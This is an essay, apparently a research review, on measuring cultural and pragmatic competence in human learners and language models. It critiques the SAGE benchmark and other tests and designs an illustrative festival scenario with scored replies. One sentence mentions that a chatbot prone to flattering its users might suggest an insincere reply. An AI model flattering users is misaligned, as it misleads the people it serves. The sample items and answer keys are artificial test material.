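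The method is laborious. For his doctoral thesis, *Measuring interlanguage pragmatic knowledge of Chinese EFL learners*, Liu needed 213 people to develop tests of requests and apologies, and 200 learners then took the tests.

Requiring agreement also creates a problem that matters more for cross-cultural questions. Liu kept a situation only if the Chinese students and the native English speakers agreed at least 70% of the time about the relationship and the size of the request, which removed six of the 24. He then dropped another six because no set of options got enough agreement from the native speakers. Both decisions make sense in a test of English manners, which needs a clear standard. But a test of how to handle cultural misalignment needs the situations that the two cultures saw differently, and a test that accepts several answers has to deal with those where people within one culture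 disagreed about the reply.

In *Developing an empirically-driven aural multiple-choice DCT*, Bardovi-Harlig and Su (2023) used the same idea to test conventional expressions, the ready-made phrases that people expect on particular occasions. Test-takers hear the options instead of reading them. In the first version, the options were recordings of learners from an earlier speaking test. For the second, native speakers of American English re-recorded the learners' words so that a foreign accent was no longer a clue. The researchers gave the revised test to 251 students in China and 89 native speakers, and compared the phrases that learners chose with those that learners produced when speaking. They conclude that the test gives teachers a practical alternative to transcribing and analysing recordings.

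### Asking for the explanation instead of the reply

Trainers who prepared people to work abroad used a different method, the culture assimilator. This is a self-teaching course built from critical incidents, short accounts of encounters in which a visitor and a local misunderstand each other. After each incident, the trainee chooses among several explanations of what happened and gets feedback on the choice. A trainee who chooses wrongly learns why and tries again. *The Culture Assimilator* (1971), by Fred Fiedler, Terence Mitchell and Harry Triandis, describes the method. By then there were versions for several countries, including Thailand, Greece and Iran.

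The autograph scene would make a typical incident. The trainee reads that a fan asked for a signature but refused it after seeing the red pen, and then has to say why. Possible explanations are that the fan wanted a longer message, found the signer's manner too casual, or associates a name in red with death. A trainee who blames the signer's manner would learn that nothing in the story suggests rudeness, and that the fan hesitated only when the pen touched the paper.

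The important change is asking why the fan refused instead of what to say next, because the first question can have one defensible correct answer even when the second cannot. But it tests only half of the skill, since someone may understand the refusal perfectly and still laugh in response.

In a test, all wrong answers can count the same, but the writer of an assimilator has to explain in the feedback why each one is wrong. If the writer can't explain what is wrong with an option, it probably isn't wrong.

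Fiedler and his colleagues reported laboratory and field studies in which the training appeared to help people get on with members of the other culture. This is evidence that the training works, but it does not show that people who choose more of the right explanations behave better abroad, because practice and feedback could help everyone regardless of their score.

### Whether scores predicted behaviour

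Few testers have observed learners in real conversations, so most of the evidence compares one test with another. Role play is the test closest to ordinary behaviour, because the learner has to speak and the other person answers. Enochs and Yoshitake-Strain found that role-play scores shared 29% of their variation with scores for recorded spoken replies, 16% with scores for written replies, and 0.1% with multiple-choice scores.

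Chance error in the multiple-choice test cannot fully explain why the two tests shared only 0.1% of their variance. The most that two tests can share is the product of their reliabilities, which here is $0.56 \times 0.86 \approx 0.48$, or 48%. With only 25 students, though, the true overlap could be much higher than 0.1%.

Self-assessment did no better, despite having the highest reliability of all. Students' predictions of their performance shared none of the variation in their role-play scores, and even their ratings of role plays they had just performed shared only 5% of the variation in the raters' scores. Enochs and Yoshitake-Strain suggest that students may judge themselves as well as the raters do, partly because both sets of ratings averaged exactly 78.88. But the averages can be equal even when students and raters disagree a great deal about individuals. Some students were consistently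 too confident and others consistently too modest, and that consistency raises the reliability figure.

The students' experience abroad provides another check on the tests. Five of the 25 students had lived overseas for at least a year, most of them attending international schools that taught mainly in English. They averaged 93 points in the role play, while the groups with a few weeks abroad or less averaged 74 and 77. But as a group, the same five students scored lowest on the multiple-choice test. Their scores on the TOEFL, a standard English exam, were almost identical to everyone else's. Five students are too few for a firm conclusion, but the low score of the most experienced group is a reason to doubt the multiple-choice test.

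Liu's multiple-choice test did much better by one measure, sharing 46% of its variation with written replies to the same situations, compared with 5% for the two formats in Japan. But it may have partly measured skill at taking tests. Third-year students averaged 38.7 points out of 60 on it and first-years 34.1, while on the written version the first-years were very slightly ahead. Liu suggests that Chinese pupils practise multiple choice from primary school and that the stronger students had become better at it. He did not use role play, so his results provide little evidence about conversation.

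Written answers to completion tasks are imperfect evidence of how people behave. Grabowski cites several studies in which they did not resemble real speech. People usually refuse or complain over several turns and adjust to the other person's reaction, but a completion task allows them only one line.

### What carries over to language models

The same grid of situations can be used to test models almost unchanged. A test designer can make the signer a pop star, a classmate or the fan's future employer and see whether the model's advice changes. Scoring appropriateness separately from grammar is even more useful for models than for people, because a model's fluent wording can hide an inappropriate answer.

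Liu's way of finding wrong options needs new material if it is to be used on language models. His distractors tempted Chinese students because Chinese students had written them, and their mistakes came from a particular first language, upbringing and kind of schooling. A language model has no first language or home culture in that sense. It learned from the writing of people from many places, and though it may favour the habits of some over others, it won't necessarily make a Chinese learner's mistakes. The equivalent for models is to collect free-text answers from several of them and have members of the culture being tested pick out the bad ones.

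Designers of tests for language models also can't compare scores with time spent abroad, because no models have lived in Korea. Enochs and Yoshitake-Strain could question their multiple-choice test because they knew, independently of any score, which students had more experience.

In one respect, however, models are easier to test than people. A learner's written apology may be a poor substitute for what the learner would say aloud. But when someone asks a chatbot what to write to an offended colleague, the written answer is the behaviour being tested. A free-text test question can reproduce that request almost exactly, at least for the first reply.

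## How can an item reward attitude, pragmatic fit and awareness of misalignment?

The raters who scored learners' apologies from 1 to 5 could accept several good replies, but they gave each one a single score, so a cold reply and a clumsy one might both get a 3. In the guidelines for SAGE, their December 2025 benchmark, Guo and colleagues suggest a way to distinguish such replies. They tell question writers to avoid "binary A/B correctness" and to explain each answer by its attitude, pragmatic fit and awareness of misalignment.

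The guidelines don't define these terms, so a grader has to define them first. Attitude can mean the stance a reply takes towards the other person's culture. Pragmatic fit is how well the reply suits the people, their relationship, the purpose and the setting. Awareness of misalignment means noticing that two people attach different meanings to the same thing, and accounting for it in the reply.

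### Making the three qualities visible in text

A grader can judge attitude only by the stance a reply takes. Nejadgholi and colleagues list ways of mishandling cultural difference, such as presenting one culture as more advanced. These come from the early stages of a model that Milton Bennett published in 1986. At the later stages, people openly acknowledge a difference and describe it from more than one side. The stages therefore give a grader examples for both ends of an attitude scale.

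The *Intercultural Knowledge and Competence VALUE Rubric*, from the Association of American Colleges and Universities (AAC&U), offers useful wording for the steps in between. At its lowest level of curiosity, a student states minimal interest in other cultures. One level up, the student asks simple or surface questions, and at the top the student asks complex questions and looks for answers that reflect several cultural perspectives. But AAC&U designed the rubric for institutions to discuss student learning, not for grading, and nobody could reach the top level in a two-line reply. More curiosity isn't always better either, since a string of searching questions may be welcome in a seminar but tiresome at a funeral.

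Speakers also show awareness of misalignment through what Saha and colleagues call explication and negotiation. In the autograph scene, the signer might explain that red ink means nothing special to him, or ask whether the pen is the problem. Either remark would be evidence that he has noticed a mismatch.

Defining three scales doesn't guarantee that they measure three separate things. In the Igbo test, the scores for accuracy and richness almost completely coincided. Uzor and colleagues suggest testing this link with items that separate the two, for example by producing answers that are accurate but thin, or elaborate but wrong. Likewise, an item here needs to allow both replies that are kind but oblivious and replies that are perceptive but rude.

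### How SAGE builds its questions

Guo and colleagues first collected 210 "core concepts", ideas that scholars inside a culture have defined and debated. The concepts fall into nine categories, from metaphor and everyday life to ethics, religion and cosmology. Four experts proposed concepts that recur across cultures. A language model suggested concepts specific to one culture, and the experts decided which to keep. Each concept has a card with a definition, notes on how people use it, at least one scholarly source, and a note on its counterpart in the other culture.

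A concept may have a full counterpart, a partial one or none, as in the examples of *guójiā* and *yuán*. This affects what a question can test. With a full counterpart, a model only has to match the two concepts. With a partial one, it has to identify how much of the meaning carries over. With none, it has to explain the idea without implying that an equivalent exists.

The experts' sources make the concepts easy to check, but they are weighted towards meanings that scholars have written down. People at a party may hold a looser or newer version. Language is also only a rough indication of culture. One SAGE scenario pairs China's Mid-Autumn Festival with Mexico's Day of the Dead, while another example in the paper concerns dining etiquette in Spain. A question in Spanish therefore needs to specify the country, and sometimes the region or family, before anyone can judge the answer.

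Guo and colleagues then placed the concepts in 15 kinds of scene, including poetry readings, film discussions, art tours, weddings, mourning rituals, conversations about song lyrics and dream workshops. In a typical scene, two people interpret the same butterfly, bridge or flame differently. Fire or flames appear in nine of the 15 descriptions and bridges in six, so the scenes vary more than the symbols do.

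The ambiguity should come from the scene, not from the wording of the question. The model has to infer the concept from the scene's details without being given its name. Reviewers rejected scenes that were too obscure or too obvious, and looked for ones with several plausible readings that reflect different cultural assumptions.

Many of the settings still contain a large hint. People usually go to a poetry reading or an art exhibition to interpret things, so a remark about a butterfly's meaning is unsurprising there. A model can guess that interpretations will differ without recognising any particular difference. Misalignment is harder to notice when the people in the scene are doing something else, such as signing an autograph or serving food.

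*CRISP* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check for such hints. The system writes a scene around a cultural norm. One language model, which hasn't been shown the norm, tries to infer it from the scene and decide what to do. A second model compares the attempt with the norm and checks whether the scene gave the norm away. If it did, the scene is revised.

The same procedure could make a test too easy. The system also sends a scene back if the first model misses the norm or chooses an unsuitable action, and discards it after a fixed number of failed attempts, so every surviving scene is one that this model eventually handled well. Some of the discarded scenes were probably unclear, but others may have been good questions about a mismatch that the model couldn't detect.

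People reviewed SAGE's questions in three rounds. Two reviewers rated each question from 1 to 5 on whether it represented the culture faithfully, whether it required inference beyond factual recall, and whether the language sounded natural. Questions that averaged below 4 on any of these had to be revised or dropped. If the two ratings differed by more than a point, a third person decided. "What does a red envelope mean?" would fail, for example, because it asks only for a fact. Guo and colleagues report that 97.3% of the questions passed.

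SAGE reports 4,530 questions after review, but this total may count some of them twice. It adds 1,365 questions from the original concepts to 3,165 listed after a language-model expansion. In each of the nine categories in each language, the count after the expansion is exactly 100 higher than the count before it. The concept counts after the expansion clearly include the original concepts. If the question counts also include the original questions, SAGE has 3,165 different questions.

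### An example at a festival altar

The item below is an illustration, not a SAGE question.

> Ximena is celebrating the Day of the Dead with her family in Oaxaca, Mexico. Beside the family altar, she gives her guest Lin a sugar skull with "Lin" written on it in icing. Lin, who arrived from Chengdu in China last week, goes quiet. She puts the skull face down on the table and says she isn't hungry. Ximena's relatives are watching. Ximena texts a chatbot to ask what to say to Lin. Write one or two sentences for her.

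In Mexico, a sugar skull with a friend's name on it can be an affectionate, joking present. In China, many people avoid mentioning death on festive occasions, and a guest might see her own name on a skull as a bad omen or even a curse. The stem mentions neither interpretation. Lin's remark about not being hungry is the trap, because the chatbot may take it at face value and treat the problem as one of appetite. She may really not be hungry, so a good reply shouldn't depend on being certain of the reason.

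A grader could give each reply 0, 1 or 2 points for each quality:

| Quality | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude | Mocks Lin's possible reading or treats Ximena's as superior | Polite, but shows no interest in how Lin sees it | Treats Lin's reaction as reasonable and leaves her a choice |
| Pragmatic fit | Would make the moment worse | Usable but awkward | Sounds like a friend and eases the moment |
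| Misalignment awareness | No sign that the skull could be the problem | Suggests that the skull may have upset Lin | Recognises that the skull may mean different things to the two women |

Here are four possible replies, with the scores they might earn:

| What Ximena could say | Attitude | Fit | Awareness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. "Sorry, I should have explained! We give these to people we love, but I can see it might look different to you. Shall I put it away?" | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
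| B. "No problem! Come and help me light the candles." | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| C. "I know you Chinese think skulls are bad luck, but we're not scared of death here. It's only sugar!" | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| D. "I apologise for any distress. Our cultures assign different meanings to images of mortality, and I would value the opportunity to learn about yours." | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Replies other than Reply A could also earn six points. For example, Ximena might quietly tell Lin that the skull is a sign of friendship and ask whether she would prefer some bread. The scales reward what the two replies have in common without requiring the same words.

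Replies B and C tie at three points for almost opposite reasons. B lets Lin leave the table gracefully, but it doesn't show that Ximena understands what happened, so she might give Lin another skull. In C, Ximena recognizes the mismatch but sneers at it. C earns a point for fit because it is short, chatty and explains that the gift is harmless, but it gives Lin no comfortable way to answer in front of the family.

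A chatbot that always answered like B and one that always answered like C would get the same total on a test full of such items, but their developers would need to fix different problems. The first misses cultural cues, while the second recognises them but is rude about them. Counting attitude twice would put B ahead by four points to three, and counting awareness twice would put C ahead by five to three. The total depends on a judgement about what matters most, which is why some graders use weighted rubrics.

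D's total is also misleading. D beats B by a point, even though it would make too much of a brief silence in front of Ximena's relatives. Its high score for awareness and attitude makes up for the fact that no friend would say it. A test designer can avoid this by publishing the three scores separately or by requiring at least one point for each quality to pass. Only A would pass under that rule.

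A weakness of the awareness scale is that it can only reward awareness that is visible in the reply. A tactful host might understand exactly why Lin turned the skull over and still say B, to spare her an explanation in front of strangers. In a community that values indirectness, that could be the best of the four replies, but a grader who sees only B can't tell whether the host was being tactful or didn't understand.

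One solution is to wait until the model has replied, then ask why Lin might have put the skull face down. The grader can then score the reply for attitude and fit, and the explanation for awareness. Asking for the explanation first would reveal to the model that there is something to explain. Yuan and colleagues use a similar separation when they train models. One part of their system scores only the answer, while another also takes in the model's reasons and scores whether they draw on the relevant norm.

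None of the three qualities covers factual accuracy. A courteous reply could include an invented Chinese legend about sugar and still earn full marks. Reply C attributes a belief to "you Chinese" as if everyone in China shared it, and only the attitude scale penalizes that. A real version of this item would need a separate check on facts, and people from Oaxaca and Chengdu to say whether they accept the two readings and the scores.

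### What SAGE scored instead

Guo and colleagues graded 83% of SAGE by exact match with a reference answer rather than by the three qualities. Of the 4,530 questions, 2,830 are multiple choice and 920 are true or false, and all of these are graded this way. A question could pass the review because it allowed several plausible readings, but only one of them would earn credit. If the four replies to Ximena were answer options with A as the key, B, C and D would all score zero.

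The remaining 780 questions ask for a short answer, which experts grade from 0 to 100 on "cultural nuance, contextual fit, and reasoning coherence". Contextual fit is close to pragmatic fit, and a grader might count awareness of misalignment as part of cultural nuance. Coherence is a new criterion, and attitude is no longer listed. Reply C is coherent and shows some knowledge of both cultures, so it could score quite well despite its contempt.

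The format creates another problem, because the models had to give their short answers as concise bullet points. Bullet points work for explaining what a skull symbolises, but they are a poor test of how a model would speak to an uneasy guest, since people rarely use lists to comfort each other.

Guo and colleagues don't publish weights for the three criteria or a measure of how far the graders agreed. They say experts developed scoring keys over several rounds, but they don't print the keys. They also don't explain how they combined marks out of 100 with exact-match results to get their reported averages. If every question counted equally, the short answers could contribute at most 0.17 to a score between 0 and 1.

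Guo and colleagues report high agreement among the people who reviewed the questions, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.87. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and 1 is perfect. This figure doesn't cover the people who graded the answers. It probably also overstates how much the reviewers agreed, because Guo and colleagues kept only questions on which the reviewers largely agreed.

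Yuan and colleagues use a simpler method and provide more evidence for it. Their test has 222 open-ended questions, and a language model gives each answer a single mark from 1 to 5 for how appropriate it is. On a sample of answers, agreement between human graders was 0.70 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and agreement between the humans and the model was 0.73. A single mark can't separate B from C, but these figures show roughly how reproducible it is. Three separate marks would need the same check for each quality, since graders may well agree about fit but not attitude.

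### Scores below guessing

The best average in SAGE without any help was 0.41, by GPT-4o in Chinese. The worst were 0.04 in Chinese and 0.03 in Spanish, by a small model that the paper calls LLaMA2.5-7B in some places and LLaMA2.7B in others. These scores are too low to reflect cultural knowledge alone. A model that guessed on the true/false questions and failed everything else would average about 0.10. If the multiple-choice questions have four options each, guessing on those as well would bring the average to about 0.26:

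$$\frac{2830 \times 0.25 + 920 \times 0.5}{4530} \approx 0.26$$

Eight of the 14 averages in the main results are below that level. Guo and colleagues describe 0.04 as near random and 0.41 as only marginally above chance, which can't both be right for the same test.

They may have counted every non-response as wrong. Small models often ignore instructions about format, such as writing "Correct Answer" before the chosen option. A model that rambled or refused would score zero on questions where guessing would score about 50%. Failing to answer doesn't show whether a model understands the symbolism of a bridge, although it's reasonable to penalise a chatbot for it. Separate figures for wrong and missing answers would have shown whether this explanation is right.

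A model can also genuinely score below chance. *CultureForest* (2026), a benchmark about social norms in 53 countries and regions, includes a version in which a model must judge four options separately and get all four right. Coin-flipping would succeed about 6% of the time, but the small model Phi-3.5-mini scored 0.5%. The researchers examined the errors and ruled out formatting as the cause. A model that approves of almost everything will fail nearly every such question, because three of the four options are inappropriate. This explains low scores on SAGE less well, because each true/false question there is scored separately.

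SAGE's scores come from older models. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and the most recent model in the main results, Qwen3-14B, dates from April 2025. In *CultureForest*, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored between 92% and 96% on multiple-choice questions. *CCU-Bench* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on symbols from China, Japan and Mexico and reports an average of 57.8%. Matching symbols across cultures was the hardest part. The three tests have different questions and scoring rules, so comparing their figures doesn't measure progress, but the newer results are a good reason not to quote 0.41 as the current state of the art.

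### Did the models already know?

Guo and colleagues also wanted to know why models failed. A model might lack the cultural knowledge, or it might have the knowledge and not use it in a scene that doesn't name the concept. They therefore ran the test again with help. In one condition, the prompt included a one-sentence definition of the concept, and in another it included a detailed account of how the cultures differ. These are the average scores in Chinese for five of the seven models:

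| Model | No explanation | One sentence | Detailed account |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.35 |

In Spanish, GPT-4o's score rose from 0.40 to 0.75 with a single sentence and to 0.81 with the detailed account, although the paper's text gives the last figure as 0.86. Guo and colleagues conclude that models often have the relevant knowledge but fail to retrieve and apply it.

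The experiment can't establish that, because the explanation may have supplied the knowledge. Suppose the prompt told a chatbot that Mexicans give friends sugar skulls with their names on them as a sign of affection, and that some Chinese guests could take this as a bad omen. A chatbot that knew neither fact beforehand could then choose reply A. Its success would show that it can use an explanation, which is valuable but isn't the ability in dispute.

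One of the paper's examples supports this doubt. All the models got a question wrong with no explanation and again with the one-sentence definition. They answered correctly only after reading a detailed account of the concept in that context, and by then the prompt may have contained most of the answer. Guo and colleagues also interpret similar gains differently. They take the general improvement as a sign that models have the knowledge, but suggest that the Qwen models, which improved steeply, may lack a grounding in global cultural concepts.

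They also say that explanations helped more in Spanish than in Chinese, and attribute this to greater cultural distance. But in their table, all seven models gained more from the detailed account in Chinese than in Spanish. GPT-4o, for example, gained 0.50 in Chinese and 0.41 in Spanish. These averages therefore don't support the argument about cultural distance.

A fairer reminder would name the custom without explaining it. If the words "sugar skull with a friend's name" were enough to change GPT-4o's answer, the model must have already known something about the custom. Another useful comparison would be a made-up custom, which no model could know in advance. If explaining it raised scores as much as explaining the real one, prior knowledge would have little to do with the improvement.

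*CultureForest* separates knowledge of norms from their use more carefully, testing each norm on its own before looking at how a model handles the scene. A model counts as knowing a norm only if it accepts the correct statement and rejects its opposite. Most models did better on scenes whose norms they knew, but for the smallest models, knowing the norms made almost no difference. GPT-5.2 had the highest accuracy among the leading models despite knowing the fewest norms. When the researchers supplied the norms to every model, the ranking stayed much the same.

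In *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026), Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, picked the identity linked to a cultural cue 89% of the time when asked directly, but used the same link only 26% of the time when a decision required it. This is stronger evidence of unused knowledge than SAGE provides, because the model itself supplied the information.

*Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a preliminary study in which models listed the culture-specific expressions in a sentence, explained them and suggested translations. Each model then translated the sentence using its own notes. Several models produced more accurate and better adapted translations this way. Because the notes came from the models, the researchers hadn't supplied the missing knowledge. The study concerned translation rather than conversation.

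The same method would work with Ximena's question. A model could write down what a named skull might mean to each woman, then use those notes to draft a reply. If the notes changed its reply from B to A, the model had known about the two readings but hadn't used them. Some models may have nothing useful to write down, since Zhang and colleagues found that gaps in cultural knowledge were among the main causes of failure in their test.

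## What makes a wrong option a useful trap?

Guo and colleagues put cultural traps into 83% of SAGE's multiple-choice and true/false questions. A good trap makes a wrong answer informative. If a model doesn't choose Ximena's best reply to Lin, the reply it chooses could show whether it missed the problem with the skull, denied there was one, or saw it but was rude.

### SAGE's six types of option

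The SAGE paper sorts options into six types and gives five sample sentences for each. The table adapts them to the festival scene, just after Lin has told Ximena that her own name on a skull feels like a bad omen.

| Type | SAGE's description | What Ximena might say |
|---|---|---|
| Open inquiry | Low risk, promotes dialogue | "I had no idea. Will you tell me more about that?" |
| Projection of one's own meaning | Mild misunderstanding | "Here it just means we like you. I assumed you'd see it that way too." |
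| Value judgement | High risk, emotional conflict | "I could never agree with seeing a skull like that." |
| High conflict | Cultural clash | "Surely nobody still believes that sort of thing?" |
| Universalist fallacy | Highly misleading | "But a sugar skull is a happy thing to anyone, isn't it?" |
| Faulty analogy | Faulty comparison | "So it's like breaking a mirror is for us?" |

Guo and colleagues present all six as traps for use in distractors, yet they describe one of them, open inquiry, as low-risk and good for dialogue. They don't say how often open inquiry is the right answer. When it is a distractor, a model may lose marks for choosing the kindest reply.

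Asking can still be a mistake. If Lin has explained herself and is close to tears, asking her for more examples would be tactless. If Ximena wants to know what a Chinese custom means, a chatbot that only tells her to ask Lin hasn't helped much. A designer who wants to use asking as a trap needs a scene like one of these.

Faulty analogies are also hard to classify because many of SAGE's samples are questions. When Ximena asks whether the skull is like a broken mirror, her comparison may be wrong, but she is checking her understanding and Lin can correct her. Many people would welcome the question. Other samples say that two symbols are basically the same, which leaves less room for correction. Whether an analogy is faulty also depends on the symbols, because SAGE includes some concepts that correspond fully across its two cultures, and for those the comparison would be right.

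The types overlap in other places. In one sample of projection, the speaker is a bit confused because the symbol means something quite different in their hometown. This response states the mismatch openly, so it could earn full marks for misalignment awareness. Value judgement and high conflict are also hard to tell apart, since a sample of value judgement calls a symbol outdated and a sample of high conflict calls it backward. Guo and colleagues don't report whether reviewers agreed on the types. They list the concentration of failures on distractors as a measure but publish no results by type, so we don't know which types misled the models.

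SAGE's review criteria add another trap, tone mismatch, in which the content of a reply may be correct but people in that culture would find its manner unsuitable. For example, "Your name on the skull upset you. Explain why" identifies the problem but sounds like an interrogation. This trap tests pragmatic fit, while most of the six types test attitude or awareness.

### How the types relate to Bennett's stages

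Guo and colleagues call their six traps "empirically-validated" and cite a 2003 paper by Mitchell Hammer, Milton Bennett and Richard Wiseman. That paper provides evidence about the Intercultural Development Inventory, a questionnaire in which people say how much they agree with statements about cultural difference. It doesn't provide evidence about answer options for language models. However, the questionnaire is based on Bennett's model of how people become more sensitive to other cultures, and several of SAGE's trap types resemble stages in that model.

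Bennett's model has six stages. In denial, people hardly notice cultural differences. In defence, they notice them and feel their own culture is superior. In minimisation, they treat differences as superficial and assume everyone is basically alike. In acceptance, they recognise that others live by different but equally complex conventions, though they may still dislike some of them. In adaptation, they can take another culture's perspective and adjust their behaviour. In integration, moving between cultures has become part of who they are.

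Projection is close to denial, because the speaker has not considered that the symbol could mean anything else. Value judgement and high conflict are forms of defence, and the universalist fallacy is a clear case of minimisation. Open inquiry fits acceptance. A faulty analogy could fit minimisation or acceptance, depending on whether the speaker insists on the comparison or offers it as a guess. Tone mismatch doesn't correspond to any one stage, since someone who fully accepts a difference can still speak too bluntly.

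The comparison also shows that SAGE has no trap type for the reversed form of defence in Bennett's model, in which people look down on their own culture and idealise another. For example, Ximena might tell Lin that the Chinese are so much wiser about death than Mexicans. A chatbot that tends to flatter its users might well suggest this reply.

The main criticism of Bennett's model is that it has everyone progress through a single sequence of stages. People can be open-minded about one culture and contemptuous of another, and a quarrel can bring back prejudices they seemed to have outgrown. The sequence also makes minimisation look like a shortcoming, but a foreign employee who stresses what she has in common with her colleagues may understand the differences well and be playing them down out of tact. Test designers can still use the stages to think of wrong options, but a model that chooses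 a universalist reply isn't necessarily at the minimisation stage.

### Traps in CAB-Igbo and BengaliFig

SAGE's types mostly describe how a speaker treats the other person. In CAB-Igbo, the benchmark on Igbo culture, Uzor and colleagues instead classify wrong options by how they distort the culture. Each of the 296 questions has three distractors, and each distractor belongs to one of four categories:

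| Category | What the wrong option does | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western default | Explains an Igbo custom by Western assumptions, such as individualism | 292 | 33% |
| Shallow description | Recognises the surface of a custom but misses its meaning | 256 | 29% |
| Neighbouring-group substitution | Replaces an Igbo practice with a Yoruba or Hausa one | 174 | 20% |
| Pan-African generalisation | Replaces an Igbo practice with a stereotype about Africa | 166 | 19% |

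The easily rejected option about "absolute egalitarianism" is a Western default. Options that substitute a neighbouring group's customs should be harder to reject, because people in Nigeria do have those customs, and a model can avoid these options only by distinguishing between the groups. Shallow descriptions may be partly true, so they could reasonably earn partial credit, but CAB-Igbo gives them zero, like the other wrong options.

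The same approach would give different traps for the festival scene. One wrong option, based on a Western default, might be that the Day of the Dead is a Mexican Halloween and that the skull had frightened Lin. Another, based on a shallow description, might be that the skull is a colourful sweet that people eat in November. Neither option is rude, so a designer working only from SAGE's list might not think of them.

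*BengaliFig* (Al Sefat, 2025), a set of 435 Bengali riddles, labels each riddle by how it misleads. One riddle asks for a "country" of three letters that makes good eating if you cut out its belly. The answer is Assam, because removing the middle letter of its Bengali name leaves *aam*, "mango". Someone who takes the riddle literally will start thinking about countries and food. Al Sefat labels 358 riddles "surface-literal", meaning that the literal reading misleads, and 57 "linguistic trick". The other 20 fall under the remaining labels, which include misdirection, old-fashioned words and multiple valid answers.

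Al Sefat had one language model write six wrong options for each riddle and another choose the three most deceptive. The instructions called for answers that suit the obvious reading, such as names of countries, and ruled out anything close to the correct answer. Such options make good traps in a riddle, where people who know the trick usually agree on the solution. They would be less suitable for a test with partial credit, which needs some options that are nearly right.

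Models varied widely in how often they fell for surface-literal traps, from 47.6% of them for Claude Sonnet 4 to 18.7% for GPT-5. Across the eight models, this rate correlated with overall accuracy at −0.89. Most of that correlation is built into the test. Surface-literal riddles make up 82% of the set and every wrong option was a trap, so falling for these traps is almost the same as answering wrongly. The two models' overall error rates were similar to their trap rates, at 49.2% and 17.7%. Al Sefat calls the analysis exploratory. Too few people volunteered for a human comparison, so we don't know how many Bengali speakers would fall for the same traps.

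Conversations can contain surface-literal traps too, such as Lin's remark that she isn't hungry.

### The festival question with five options

This version of the festival item uses the original scene, in which Lin hasn't explained why she turned the skull over. The question is which of five replies a chatbot should suggest to Ximena, and an answer can earn up to three points.

| Option | What Ximena could say | Type | Credit |
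|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "That was meant as a present for a friend, but maybe your name on a skull feels wrong. Shall I take it away?" | Best answer | 3 |
| 2 | "I may have done something wrong with the skull, and I'm sorry. Would you like to tell me what it means to you?" | Open inquiry | 2 |
| 3 | "Is this a bit like Qingming, when your family takes food to the graves? We put these out for our dead relatives too." | Faulty analogy | 1 |
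| 4 | "That's fine, nobody has to eat right now! I'll wrap the skull up so you can take it home with you for later." | Literal reading | 1 |
| 5 | "It's only a bit of fun! Everyone knows that a sugar skull is a happy thing, so there's no need to look worried." | Universalist fallacy | 0 |

Option 1 explains what the gift meant, recognises that Lin may see it differently and offers to remove it. The "maybe" matters because Ximena is only guessing why Lin turned the skull over.

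Option 2 is also considerate, and some people would prefer it. It gets one point less because Lin would have to explain an awkward feeling in front of her hosts. If people from Oaxaca and Chengdu liked it just as much as option 1, it should get three points as well.

Option 3 is friendly, takes an interest in Lin's traditions, and makes a sensible comparison between the Day of the Dead and Qingming, a spring festival when Chinese families tend their ancestors' graves. But Lin has just seen her own name on a skull, and hearing that these skulls are for dead relatives could confirm her fear. The same comparison might have deserved full credit if she had asked why there was bread on the altar.

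Option 4 is kind and relieves Lin of the pressure to eat, but it treats the problem as a lack of appetite, so she would have to take the skull home.

Option 5 tells Lin that her reaction makes no sense, since "everyone" knows better. It also draws the family's attention to how worried she looks.

All the options are 23 words long, so a model can't use length to pick the answer. They also leave out the rudest traps. An option that called Lin superstitious would represent one of SAGE's types, but few models would choose it, so the item would effectively have only four options. Writing several tempting options is difficult in other subjects too. Sherman, Herman and colleagues (2020), in *Experiences and Lessons Learned Creating and Validating Concept Inventories for Cybersecurity*, describe writing five-option questions to test whether students understand computer security. They usually found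 it easy to write two or three good distractors, but hard to write the fourth.

Partial credit makes guessing more profitable. On this item, a random choice earns 1.4 points on average, or 47% of the maximum, compared with 20% if only option 1 counted. A raw score of 50% would therefore be poor. For a test made up of such items, a designer can adjust the average score per item, $\bar{s}$, so that guessing gives 0 and always choosing the best answer gives 1:

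$$\text{adjusted score} = \frac{\bar{s} - 1.4}{3 - 1.4}$$

### Checking that a distractor works

The simplest check is whether anyone chooses the distractor. A common rule of thumb is that at least 5% of test-takers should, because an option nobody picks only makes the test longer. The rule isn't much use with a handful of models, since one model out of eight is already 12.5%.

A useful wrong option should also attract weaker test-takers more often than stronger ones. Rodriguez, Kettler and Elliott (2014), in *Distractor Functioning in Modified Items for Test Accessibility*, say that effective distractors should attract lower-ability students, including those with misconceptions. To check this, a tester can group test-takers by total score and compare their choices. Cal State East Bay's *Discriminative Item Analysis* uses the top 27% of students, the middle 46% and the bottom 27%. If the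 top group prefers a distractor to the keyed answer, the key may be wrong or the question may have two good answers.

Members of the culture should reject a cultural item's distractor, and do so for the reason the writer intended. Guo and colleagues had native speakers check that SAGE's distractors were culturally plausible, but a plausible option might also be acceptable. Suppose ten people from Chengdu all reject option 5. The option is working as intended if they say it dismisses Lin's feelings. But if they say nobody talks like that, the option is testing style, and a model could avoid it without recognising the universalist assumption.

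Sherman and colleagues used a procedure that would suit this kind of review. Experts answered each question, saw the answer the team considered correct, commented on it, and then voted to accept, revise or reject the question. When they disagreed with the team, it was usually because they had assumed something the scenario didn't say, and the team often added details in response. Someone from Chengdu might likewise assume that Lin is religious, or that she has known Ximena for years. If the best reply depends on either detail, the scenario needs to mention it.

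The team also interviewed students to find out whether they had chosen wrong options for the expected reasons. This was less successful because most students had difficulty explaining their choices. Sherman and colleagues now strongly recommend a simpler way to find distractors: ask people the question without options and use their common mistakes. Liu did something similar with Chinese learners of English.

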